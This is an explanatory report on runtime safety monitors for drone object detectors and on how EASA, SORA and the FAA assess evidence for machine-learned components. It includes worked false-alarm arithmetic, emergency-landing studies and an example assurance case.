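### Why a missed object is harder to monitor

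A monitor can check the position, score and features of a doubtful bounding box, but a missed object has no box, so the monitor has to find evidence of it elsewhere in the frame.

A drone may be able to find objects its detector missed by examining boxes with scores below the threshold. But some objects get no box at any usable threshold, as Taylor, Picón and Dhakal found on road images. A track that ends in open ground also suggests a miss, but an object that the detector never found has no track. Ferreira and colleagues describe a system that compares detections from two cameras and treats a disagreement as a possible miss, but it can't flag an object that is missed in both cameras' images.

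A monitor that receives only the detector's output also misses objects that the detector misses. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a monitor for a drone air taxi that turns onboard detections into a written list of the surroundings. A model that represents text as numbers then helps identify points on the route where the drone is likely to fail. The monitor could flag a correctly detected crane as a hazard, but an undetected crane would not be on the list.

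### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the detector is unreliable in 1% of frames. A monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those frames (its sensitivity) and in 5% of the reliable ones (its false-alarm rate). Out of 10,000 frames, 100 are unreliable and produce 95 correct alarms. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

At ten frames a second, this monitor raises about 30 false alarms a minute. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%, with sensitivity unchanged, for half its alarms to be correct. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, because the detector is unreliable in only 5 of the 9,410 frames without one.

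Filtering alarms over time can help. The table shows the effect of acting only when at least four of the last five frames have an alarm. Both filtered cases assume that unreliable periods last at least five frames and that the monitor's misses within them are independent. The last column also assumes that 80% of false alarms are followed by another.

| | Every alarm | Four of five, independent false alarms | Four of five, false alarms in runs |
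|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.003% | 3.1% |
| Alarms that are right | 16% | 99.7% | 24% |

Filtering works very well on random false alarms but poorly on those with a lasting cause, such as a patch of glare. It also needs at least four frames, or 0.4 seconds, during which another aircraft closing at 60 metres per second gets 24 metres nearer.

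*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) shows how false alarms can disrupt a simulated car. The car used a YOLOv5 detector to decide when to brake, and in 53 runs a pedestrian stepped out in front of it. A monitor checked the image's contrast and the consistency of the bounding boxes, and stopped the car at any alarm. It caught 76% of the frames with a detection error and raised false alarms in only 6.5% of all frames. Yet it prevented just half of the accidents, and it reduced the car's availability by 80% because a single alarm ended the run.

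### The emergency-landing study

*Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) presents a monitor for a drone that has to land in a city after losing its navigation. The example is a 7-kilogram drone that carries medical equipment such as defibrillators at about 120 metres. The worst outcome in the paper's hazard analysis is a landing on a busy road, which could kill several people even if the drone uses a parachute. The drone therefore has to find an area away from roads, fly there and open its parachute.

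The landing-zone model, MSDnet, uses semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class instead of drawing boxes around objects. It was trained on UAVid, a set of city images taken at an angle from a drone and labelled with eight classes. UAVid doesn't distinguish busy roads from quiet ones, so the system avoids all roads and cars.

The monitor runs MSDnet repeatedly with Monte Carlo dropout. For each pixel, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the road score, and accepts the pixel as safe only if

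μ + 3σ ≤ 0.125

The limit is one-eighth (0.125), the score each class would get from a random guess. A pixel with a mean of 0.05 passes if σ is 0.02, because the mean plus 3σ is 0.11, but fails if σ is 0.03, because the total is then 0.14. The same test applies to parked and moving cars. Because every pixel has a road score, the monitor can find a road that MSDnet labelled as something else, which a monitor that checks only boxes can't do.

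Ten runs on a 1024 by 1024 pixel patch took just under 5 seconds on an Nvidia Quadro P5000 graphics card, and a full image took over a minute. MSDnet therefore first proposes a landing zone, and the monitor checks only the area around it. If the monitor rejects the zone, the drone tries another or ends the flight.

The published test used two images, one from UAVid's test set and one from the internet that showed a different scene at sunset, from a different altitude. The monitor checked smaller areas chosen by hand, with and without roads. MSDnet did reasonably well on the first image and clearly failed on the second. The monitor flagged much of the road area that MSDnet had missed, and raised no alarm in an area of the sunset image where none was expected. But it missed many areas containing roads. The study gives no error rates, and two images would be too few to estimate them.

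A larger test gave less support to dropout. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022) used 70 UAVid images, each in its original form and with five kinds of synthetic damage. This time MSDnet chose landing sites from a shrunken image, and the basic monitor reran MSDnet on full-resolution patches around those sites. The table gives that monitor's results. The last column is the average improvement in the safety of the chosen site, where 1 is the largest possible gain.

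| Image | Unsafe sites rejected | Safe sites rejected | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 81.6% | 10.5% | 0.144 |
| Changed brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% | 0.144 |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.099 |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% | 0.026 |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 |
| Pixel trap (a sensor fault) | 85.8% | 17.0% | 0.087 |

In fog, the monitor accepted a third of the unsafe sites. Under motion blur, it rejected nearly all the unsafe sites but also half of the safe ones, so it improved the final choice very little. Adding dropout did not change the share of unsafe sites rejected on undamaged images or in fog, but it raised the average checking time on undamaged images from 2 to 35 seconds. The researchers suggest that MSDnet has too few dropout layers for the method to work properly. Full resolution probably helped more because it gave the monitor information that the first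 pass lacked.

The result here also depends on the scoring method. Guerin and colleagues found that the full-resolution monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they scored it on each proposed site separately, but only about a third when they scored it on the site the drone would finally choose, because rejecting a safe site may leave the drone with no other.

### What the drone can do after an alarm

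The 2021 landing study sets out a sequence of responses to failures. The drone hovers if it temporarily loses an outside service, and returns to base if it permanently loses communication but can still navigate. If it can't navigate but can still control its path, it makes an emergency landing. If none of these is possible, it stops its motors and opens a parachute.

An unreliable detector complicates this sequence, because most of the responses need perception or a radio link.

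| Response | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or hover | An estimate of speed and position | Another aircraft keeps approaching |
| Climb | A sensor that covers the space above | The drone hits a cable, or objects below become too small to detect |
| Return | Position, battery power and a clear route | A new obstacle blocks the route, or the fog covers it too |
| Land | A way to find safe ground | The landing-site model uses the same faulty camera |
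| Call an operator | A radio link and time to react | The operator receives the same unclear picture |

A drone needs a fallback that doesn't depend on whatever has failed. If the camera is dirty, it could return by satellite navigation along the route it has just flown and land on a pad that staff keep clear. Finding a new landing site with the dirty camera would be much riskier. Even a planned fallback can go wrong, as when Amazon's MK30 hit a cart during its contingency landing test. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to a person can be hazardous when the system has to react quickly. If an operator takes five seconds to understand the situation, a drone at 10 metres per second flies another 50 metres.

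The drone can respond to some alarms without landing immediately. It can switch to a backup sensor, load detector weights trained on fog or examine part of the image at full resolution. These responses suit uncertain alarms better than landing does because they do little harm if the alarm is false.

### Monitoring a whole fleet

A shift inside the ODD shows up only over many flights, which a fleet completes sooner than a single drone. Besides the flight conditions, the operator can record each drone's alarm rate and number of detections and compare them with earlier months. A rise in one drone's alarm rate may be due to a dirty lens, while a rise across the fleet is more likely due to a software update or a change of season.

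These signals can change without a loss of accuracy. For example, fewer detected pedestrians may mean that fewer people are outdoors. Guérin and colleagues suggest a more direct definition of drift, in which a set of images counts as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. However, people must label some of the images to measure that accuracy.

A fleet can collect a large enough sample quickly. If recall is normally 90%, recall measured on 400 people, each from a separate flight, has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so a drop to 85% would stand out. With 100 people, the standard error is 3 points and the same drop could easily be chance. Fifty drones making eight flights a day complete 400 flights in one day, while a single drone would need 50 days.

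Ferreira and colleagues describe storing the images that triggered alarms and using them to retrain the model. These images are useful for training but give a biased estimate of accuracy, because they leave out every error the monitor missed. The operator should also label a random sample of complete frames, including frames with no boxes, because only that sample can reveal objects that both the detector and the monitor missed.

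## What evidence do aviation regulators ask for?

A regulator who has neither built a drone's detector nor watched it work has to decide whether the drone may fly. For ordinary flight software, developers supply documents that link every requirement to the code that implements it. They can't do this for a trained detector, so regulators in Europe and the United States are working out what evidence should replace those links. Most of their texts on machine learning are still drafts or guidance, and many drones fly under a risk assessment that has no separate requirements for trained models.

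### Why tracing requirements to code doesn't work

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for them, then run tests to show that the code meets them. For example, a delivery drone might be required not to descend if a person is within 3 metres of the landing point. A line of code can compare the measured distance with 3 metres and cancel the descent. A reviewer can read that line and see which requirement it serves.

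A detector has millions of learned weights. No single weight stands for "person", and nobody can tell from reading the weights whether the detector will recognise a child crouching in a dark coat. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that the training process and the weights take the place of source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. It quotes an earlier EASA research report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". With fixed weights, the detector normally returns the same boxes for the same image, but nobody can work out from the requirement which images it will get wrong.

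Test coverage also becomes uninformative. For critical software, DO-178C requires tests that execute every statement and, at the strictest level, tests that exercise every condition in every decision. But a detector's network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image. Processing a single picture of an empty car park can execute almost all of its code, so the developer could reach full coverage without testing the detector on a person.

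### Learning assurance

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, which it set out in Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA defines it as planned and systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and it must generalise and be robust enough for its use. EASA still expects the aircraft and the systems around the detector to meet conventional requirements.

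The process is usually drawn as a W. In the first half, the developer writes requirements for the detector, collects data, trains the model and tests it. In the second half, engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again there, because conversion can change the results. For example, storing weights as 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones makes a detector faster but shifts its scores slightly, so it may miss a person whose score was just above the detection threshold before conversion.

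EASA applies the process to an "AI/ML constituent", which includes the trained model and the ordinary software that prepares its input and processes its output. On a drone, this software includes the code that shrinks each frame and deletes duplicate boxes. In the trail test described earlier, shrinking the frame made the detector miss the walker in nearly every sample from the greatest height, so evidence about the network alone would have been misleading.

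EASA (2026) summarised its approach for Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026. The table combines that summary with Issue 2. The last column gives examples for a drone that must detect people where it lands.

| Subject | What the developer has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | The conditions in which the model is meant to work | Limits on altitude, light, weather and ground cover |
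| Data | Correct labels, and data that represent the whole ODD | Adults and children in varied poses and clothes, in each condition |
| Generalisation | Adequate performance on new data | Recall at sites kept out of training |
| Robustness | Reliable behaviour in all foreseeable conditions | Recall with glare, vibration or a dirty lens |
| Explainability | Suitable information for each kind of user | The reason for a refused landing |
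| Monitoring | A way to notice faults and changes in service | ODD checks in flight, and recall measured on random frames |

EASA leaves the required level of performance to the safety assessment of each aircraft, so it sets no general minimum recall for finding people.

Gathering evidence for the whole ODD can take a very large amount of data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants proof that the ODD contains no safety gaps. EASA suggests dividing it into hypercubes, which are cells like those of the search drone's ODD but with more dimensions. Eight parameters with four ranges each give 65,536 cells. Showing 90% recall in every cell would take at least 29 sightings per cell, or 1.9 million in total. To reduce that number, a developer will usually have to narrow the ODD, rule out impossible combinations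 of conditions or argue that some cells are equivalent.

Developers may also have to justify the tools they use. EASA's summary treats a tool differently depending on whether someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, a program that draws the boxes around objects in training images may need no approval of its own if people check every box. If nobody checks them, the developer has to show that the program is reliable enough for the risk.

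The right explanation of a drone's behaviour depends on who needs it. An operator may need only the picture and a message that the drone stopped its descent because a person was 2 metres from the landing point. An accident investigator needs the original frames, the low-scoring boxes that the detector rejected and the exact version of its weights. EASA includes data recording in its framework to monitor safety in service and to support investigations.

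### What can a developer promise about new images?

EASA's Objective LM-04 concerns generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. A simple bound from learning theory is

E_new ≤ E_train + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here E_train is the error rate on n independent training images, E_new is the error rate on new images from the same source, and N is the number of different models that training could have produced. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. A network with 20 million weights of 16 bits each has 2^(320,000,000) possible settings, so ln N is about 222 million. With 100,000 training images, the square root is about 33. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound gives the developer no information.

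Held-out test images avoid the problem because the developer fixes the model before using them, so N is 1. With 1,000 independent test images and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.039, so the true error rate is unlikely to be more than 3.9 percentage points above the measured one. Researchers have found tighter bounds for trained networks than the one above, but a held-out test remains the more practical evidence, although its result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

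The EASA-managed project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), funded by the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, looked for usable methods to assess generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. Its final report, published in May 2024, describes tests of these methods on three examples: speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection of aircraft for damage, and a collision-avoidance network. No method suited every kind of data. Checking that a dataset is complete is much easier when the input is a few measured numbers, as in collision avoidance, than when it is an image whose possible contents nobody can list. MLEAP therefore gave developers a collection of tools and described their limits, but did not set a pass mark for a detector.

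### The limit on critical functions

Aviation engineers give each software or hardware item a development assurance level from A to E, according to the harm its failure could cause. Level A is for items whose failure could be catastrophic, and level B is for hazardous failures. In Issue 2, EASA wrote that it would at first accept machine-learning constituents only if they contained no level A or B items, because accepted methods for some of the hardest objectives did not yet exist. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the highest level it would accept was D.

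This limit could exclude a detector that is a drone's only protection against hitting an airliner. The developer would have to design the aircraft so that a missed detection alone can't cause the worst outcome, for example by adding a conventional radar. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets of this kind as a route to certifying neural networks. But a safety net that only checks the detector's boxes won't help when the detector misses an aircraft.

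EASA may later relax the limit. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper would let a system qualify for an assurance level one step lower if it makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. The idea has some merit for drones, because a detector that misses one aircraft in ten may still be much better than none. However, the developer would need good evidence of the benefit, and even a detector that reduces accidents on average could cause new ones by making the drone swerve.

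### Is a drone without real-time human control Level 3?

EASA also classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. Whether a drone is Level 3 under its definitions depends on what the person in charge can do, however far away they are.

| How the drone uses its detector | Likely level |
|---|---|
| It marks possible people on a screen, and a searcher decides what to do | 1 |
| It steers around aircraft, while a pilot watches and can override it at any time | 2 |
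| It decides whether to land, and a remote supervisor monitors it | 3A |
| It decides whether to land, and no person is involved | 3B |

A delivery drone that makes its own landing decisions without real-time human control is therefore Level 3. An override button would not necessarily make it Level 2, because Level 2 requires a person to have full oversight and be able to override the system's actions. For example, if one supervisor watches 20 drones and needs five seconds to understand an alarm, the button is of little use when a child runs towards the landing point two seconds before touchdown. EASA warned in its September summary that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

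This classification matters because EASA's first draft rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, don't cover Level 3. The draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Yet EASA expects drones to use detectors in this way. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list obstacle detection on a delivery pad and detect-and-avoid as uses of computer vision on drones.

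EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations where the end user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the draft's two substitutes for continuous human supervision. In "remote oversight" a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and in "delegated oversight" an independent technical system takes over the supervisor's role. Neither is enough by itself to catch a person the detector misses, because a remote supervisor would get no alert and a second system may miss the same person.

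### From the EU AI Act to drone rules

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI across many industries, applies to aviation mostly through aviation law. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the law under which EASA works. When the European Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

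A drone manufacturer would therefore meet these requirements mainly by following EASA's rules, not through a separate approval under the AI Act. A detector that decides whether the landing site is clear is plausibly a safety component, while one that only counts cars normally isn't, because its errors don't endanger anyone.

EASA published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025 to turn these requirements into detailed specifications for aviation. The terms of reference for the rulemaking list unmanned-aircraft manufacturers among those affected. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the draft limits how critical an AI system may be and excludes systems that keep learning in service. The draft could still allow a model that the developer trains on the ground and then freezes.

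EASA opened NPA 2025-07 to public comment for three months. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA's replies were still pending in September 2026. EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026, with rules for particular areas of aviation. The second proposal was not on EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* list at the end of May, and Ryan still described it as a future step in September.

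EASA can approve a system before final rules exist. It says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design when existing rules don't fit. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first approvals might be for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. Approving the latter would be relevant to drones, although the pilot of a crewed aircraft can still look out of the window for other aircraft.

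### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

A regulation can require a model to be robust without explaining how engineers should document its robustness. Industry standards usually supply that detail. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and SAE International, a US-based engineering association, are writing one for machine learning through a joint committee. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983.

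ED-324 is a process standard, so it covers the steps developers follow and the records they keep. For a detector, those records would show how the developer derived the data requirements, chose and labelled the images, trained the model, and confirmed that the version on the aircraft behaves like the one that passed the tests. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) cites a draft of the standard that was open for consultation in 2025. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* still described ED-324 as in development, with a target date of December 2026.

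*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that neither ED-324 nor NPA 2025-07 includes a test of whether the documents governing an AI system are complete. If developers left a condition out of the ODD, such as snow on the ground in the earlier example, they could follow every later step correctly and still have no evidence about that condition. Outside reviewers and records from real flights can reveal some omissions, but no formal check can prove that a list includes every real-world condition that matters.

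### How SORA treats a drone

Regulators ask for most of the evidence above when they certify aircraft, but many drones don't go through certification. Europe divides drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights are low-risk and need no permission in advance, while "certified" flights, such as those carrying passengers, need approvals similar to those for crewed aircraft. Most deliveries fall into the "specific" category, where the operator usually needs permission from a national authority. The operator normally supports the request with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities.

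SORA starts with the risk to people on the ground. In version 2.5 of the method, a drone 3 metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second has a ground risk class of 6 when it flies over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The operator can lower this by one class by showing that buildings shelter most people, and by another with a suitable parachute, which brings it to 4.

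The operator then assesses how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft, on a scale from ARC-a (very unlikely) to ARC-d. The ground class and the ARC determine the SAIL, a level from I to VI. Ground class 4 and ARC-b give a SAIL of III. The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet each of SORA's safety objectives, on matters such as the drone's design, maintenance and crew training.

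For each objective, SORA separates how much safety a measure provides (its integrity) from how well the operator has shown this (its assurance). At low assurance, a declaration is generally enough. At medium assurance, the operator needs supporting evidence such as tests, simulations or operating experience. At high assurance, a competent third party has to check the claim. The weaker of the two ratings counts, so an excellent detector supported only by a declaration still has low robustness in SORA's terms. ("Robustness" here has nothing to do with fog or noise.)

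SORA has more specific requirements for avoiding other aircraft. These requirements use the risk ratio, which is the chance of a collision with the avoidance system divided by the chance without it.

| Air risk | Highest risk ratio | Aircraft to detect | Permitted loss of the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-b | 0.66 | about 50% | less than once in 100 flight hours |
| ARC-c | 0.33 | about 90% | less than once in 1,000 flight hours |
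| ARC-d | 0.1 | set by separate standards | less than once in 100,000 flight hours |

Suppose a detector finds 90% of aircraft in time and the drone then gets out of the way in 80% of those cases. Together they prevent 72% of collisions, which gives a risk ratio of 0.28. That is low enough for ARC-c but nearly three times the limit for ARC-d. The calculation leaves out collisions caused by an avoidance manoeuvre, which would raise the ratio.

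These requirements apply to the whole avoidance system, so an operator can meet them with a radio receiver, radar, a camera or a combination. SORA has no separate objective for trained models. At a low SAIL, a learned detector could therefore enter service with much less evidence about its training data than EASA's concept paper describes. That is reasonable for a light drone flying over empty fields, but harder to defend if the risk class is low only because the operator relies on a detector that nobody has independently tested.

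### The United States

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) sets out principles and planned work but gives much less detail about evidence than EASA's papers. The FAA intends to start with low-risk uses, learn from experience with them and rely on industry consensus standards where it can. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service. Developers can test a learned detector before approval, but a learning one would need continuing checks because it might later behave differently.

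For drones, the more important text is Part 108, a set of rules the FAA proposed in August 2025 for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 the White House was still reviewing the final rule, which had a statutory deadline of 7 December. The terms below are from the proposal and may change.

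Under Part 108, a drone's manufacturer would test the design against consensus standards that the FAA has accepted, then submit a declaration of compliance. The drone would not need the type certificate that the FAA requires for airliners. The FAA could ask for the evidence behind the declaration and withdraw its acceptance if the evidence was inadequate.

The proposal's right-of-way rules would determine when a drone might need a camera-based detector. A drone would have to give way to aircraft that broadcast their position, which it can locate with a radio receiver. In the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas, it would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, which it could do with cameras, radar or microphones. Elsewhere, an aircraft without a broadcasting device would in many cases have to give way to the drone. Pilots' associations have objected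 that a pilot may not see a small drone in time to give way.

If the law lets drones in most places ignore aircraft that do not broadcast their position, drones there will not need a learned aircraft detector, however useful one might be. Where drones must detect and avoid these aircraft, the required performance would come largely from the accepted standards. One existing candidate is ASTM International's F3442, which limits how often an encounter may end in a near collision. Because this is a performance requirement for the avoidance system, a manufacturer could comply without following EASA's learning assurance process.

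### For and against consensus standards

Consensus standards let engineers who know the technology write the technical details, and committees can revise them without a new law. A joint European and American standard such as ED-324/ARP6983 could also spare manufacturers from preparing two sets of evidence. Without accepted standards, regulators would have to judge each detector individually, which would be slow and could lead to inconsistent decisions. A workable system could bring considerable benefits, and *Beyond Line of Sight* (Badgi, 2026) names emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics among the uses that Part 108 could open up.

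The main objection is that companies help write the standards for their own products. A committee might set the required recall at the level current detectors achieve, even if that is too low for the risk involved. Many standards are also sold rather than published freely, so residents under a delivery route can't easily check them. Reaching consensus can also be slow. The committee behind ED-324 began work in 2019, and detectors have changed greatly since then.

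Declarations make this objection stronger. If a manufacturer chooses the test flights, labels the images and declares the result, the FAA may learn about a weak test only after an accident. Having independent reviewers check a sample of declarations, including the raw test data, would reduce this risk and cost much less than certifying every model.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people can't understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale. Taken strictly, this would exclude nearly every modern detector, since nobody can fully explain how one reaches its results. A weaker requirement is achievable, under which investigators should be able to reconstruct what the detector received and returned, and engineers should know the conditions in which it fails.

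Process standards and performance standards also miss different problems. Under a process standard, a developer can keep perfect records and still produce a detector that misses too many people. A performance standard can pass a detector whose test left out children or dusk conditions. A regulator therefore needs both measured results and evidence of how the developer chose the data and tests.

### An assurance case for a landing site

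An assurance case links a safety claim to the evidence for it. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company wants to show that its delivery drone will land within 3 metres of a person on no more than one delivery in 100,000. The drone flies only in daylight, and it climbs away if either its camera, which uses a learned detector, or a separate lidar check finds a person.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
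|---|---|---|
| A person is near the landing point in at most 2% of deliveries | Staff found people in 80 of 5,000 randomly chosen descents (1.6%) | More children are at home in the school holidays |
| The camera detector misses that person for a whole descent at most 1% of the time | No such miss in 300 independent staged descents | The actors stood in the open |
| The lidar misses at most 5% of the people the camera misses | Lidar tests on people the camera missed | Such cases are rare |
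| The drone stays within its ODD | Checks of light, position and altitude | The ODD omits a condition, such as snow |
| The drone climbs away safely after finding a person | Simulated and real flights | A cable or branch hangs above it |

If the first three rows are correct, the rate is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 100,000. The lidar row has the weakest support. Supporting a miss rate of 5% takes about 60 cases that the camera missed, with no lidar failures among them. The 300 successful descents in the second row include no such cases. If the camera misses 1% of people, the company would need about 6,000 staged descents to collect 60.

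Testing the lidar on everyone with the camera switched off would show how often the lidar misses an average person, but the people the camera misses may also be harder for the lidar to find. For example, a child under a garden umbrella is hidden from both. If the lidar misses half of the people the camera misses, instead of 5%, the rate rises to one in 10,000 deliveries, ten times the claimed limit.

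A better test would search for people the camera misses, varying pose, clothing and cover, and then run the lidar on those cases. The mix of cases won't match the mix in service, but it would show whether the lidar misses the same people. The company could also rely less on both sensors by lowering the package on a line from a safe height, or by asking customers to confirm that the area is clear. Confirmation helps only if customers look, and a person may walk into the area afterwards.

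In Europe, this drone would fall outside NPA 2025-07 if it makes the landing decision itself, because that makes it Level 3. The company would probably present its case to a national authority in a SORA application. The authority could reasonably accept the camera test and ask for more evidence on the lidar.

### Approving a retrained model

After its detector has been in service for a year, the company finds that it often misses people with umbrellas, and retrains it on more pictures of them. This may fix that weakness but create another, because even a small amount of extra training can change how the detector responds to images it used to handle correctly.

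Suppose both versions run on the same 1,000 independent sightings. The old one misses 50 people and the new one misses 40, so recall rises from 95% to 96%. The new version might have found 30 people the old one missed, and missed 20 the old one found. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 10% of the time. If most of the 20 newly missed people are crouching children, the new version may be more dangerous despite its higher recall.

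The safest rule is to treat every retrained model as a new design and repeat all the tests. That is expensive and can delay important fixes, and a company facing months of testing for each update may keep using an old model with known faults. But if companies could install new weights freely, the original approval would be almost meaningless, because the detector in service would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

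A regulator could approve a company's procedure for updating its detector in advance. The company would state which data it may add, which tests the new version must pass in each part of the operational design domain (ODD), and how many people the new version may miss that the old one detected. Changes to the network's design or its ODD would still need a full review. Each round of testing would have to include new images, because a company that repeatedly picks the version that scores best on the same images will gradually tune its detector to them.

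The company could also run the new version in silent trials on delivery flights. Proposed Issue 3 includes such "shadow operations" as a way to gather experience, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. The trials cost little because the drones are flying anyway, but staff still have to label a random sample of frames to find people that both versions miss.

The company also needs strict version control, which EASA lists as part of AI assurance. If half the fleet has new weights, an investigator must be able to tell which version was on a drone that crashed. If a drone carries separate weights for clear air and fog, the investigator must also be able to tell which set was in use. Each set is a different detector and needs its own evidence, and the company must also test the switch between them.

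The company can narrow the old model's ODD until the regulator approves the retrained one. For the detector that misses people with umbrellas, that could mean stopping deliveries when it rains, and on hot days if customers use umbrellas for shade.
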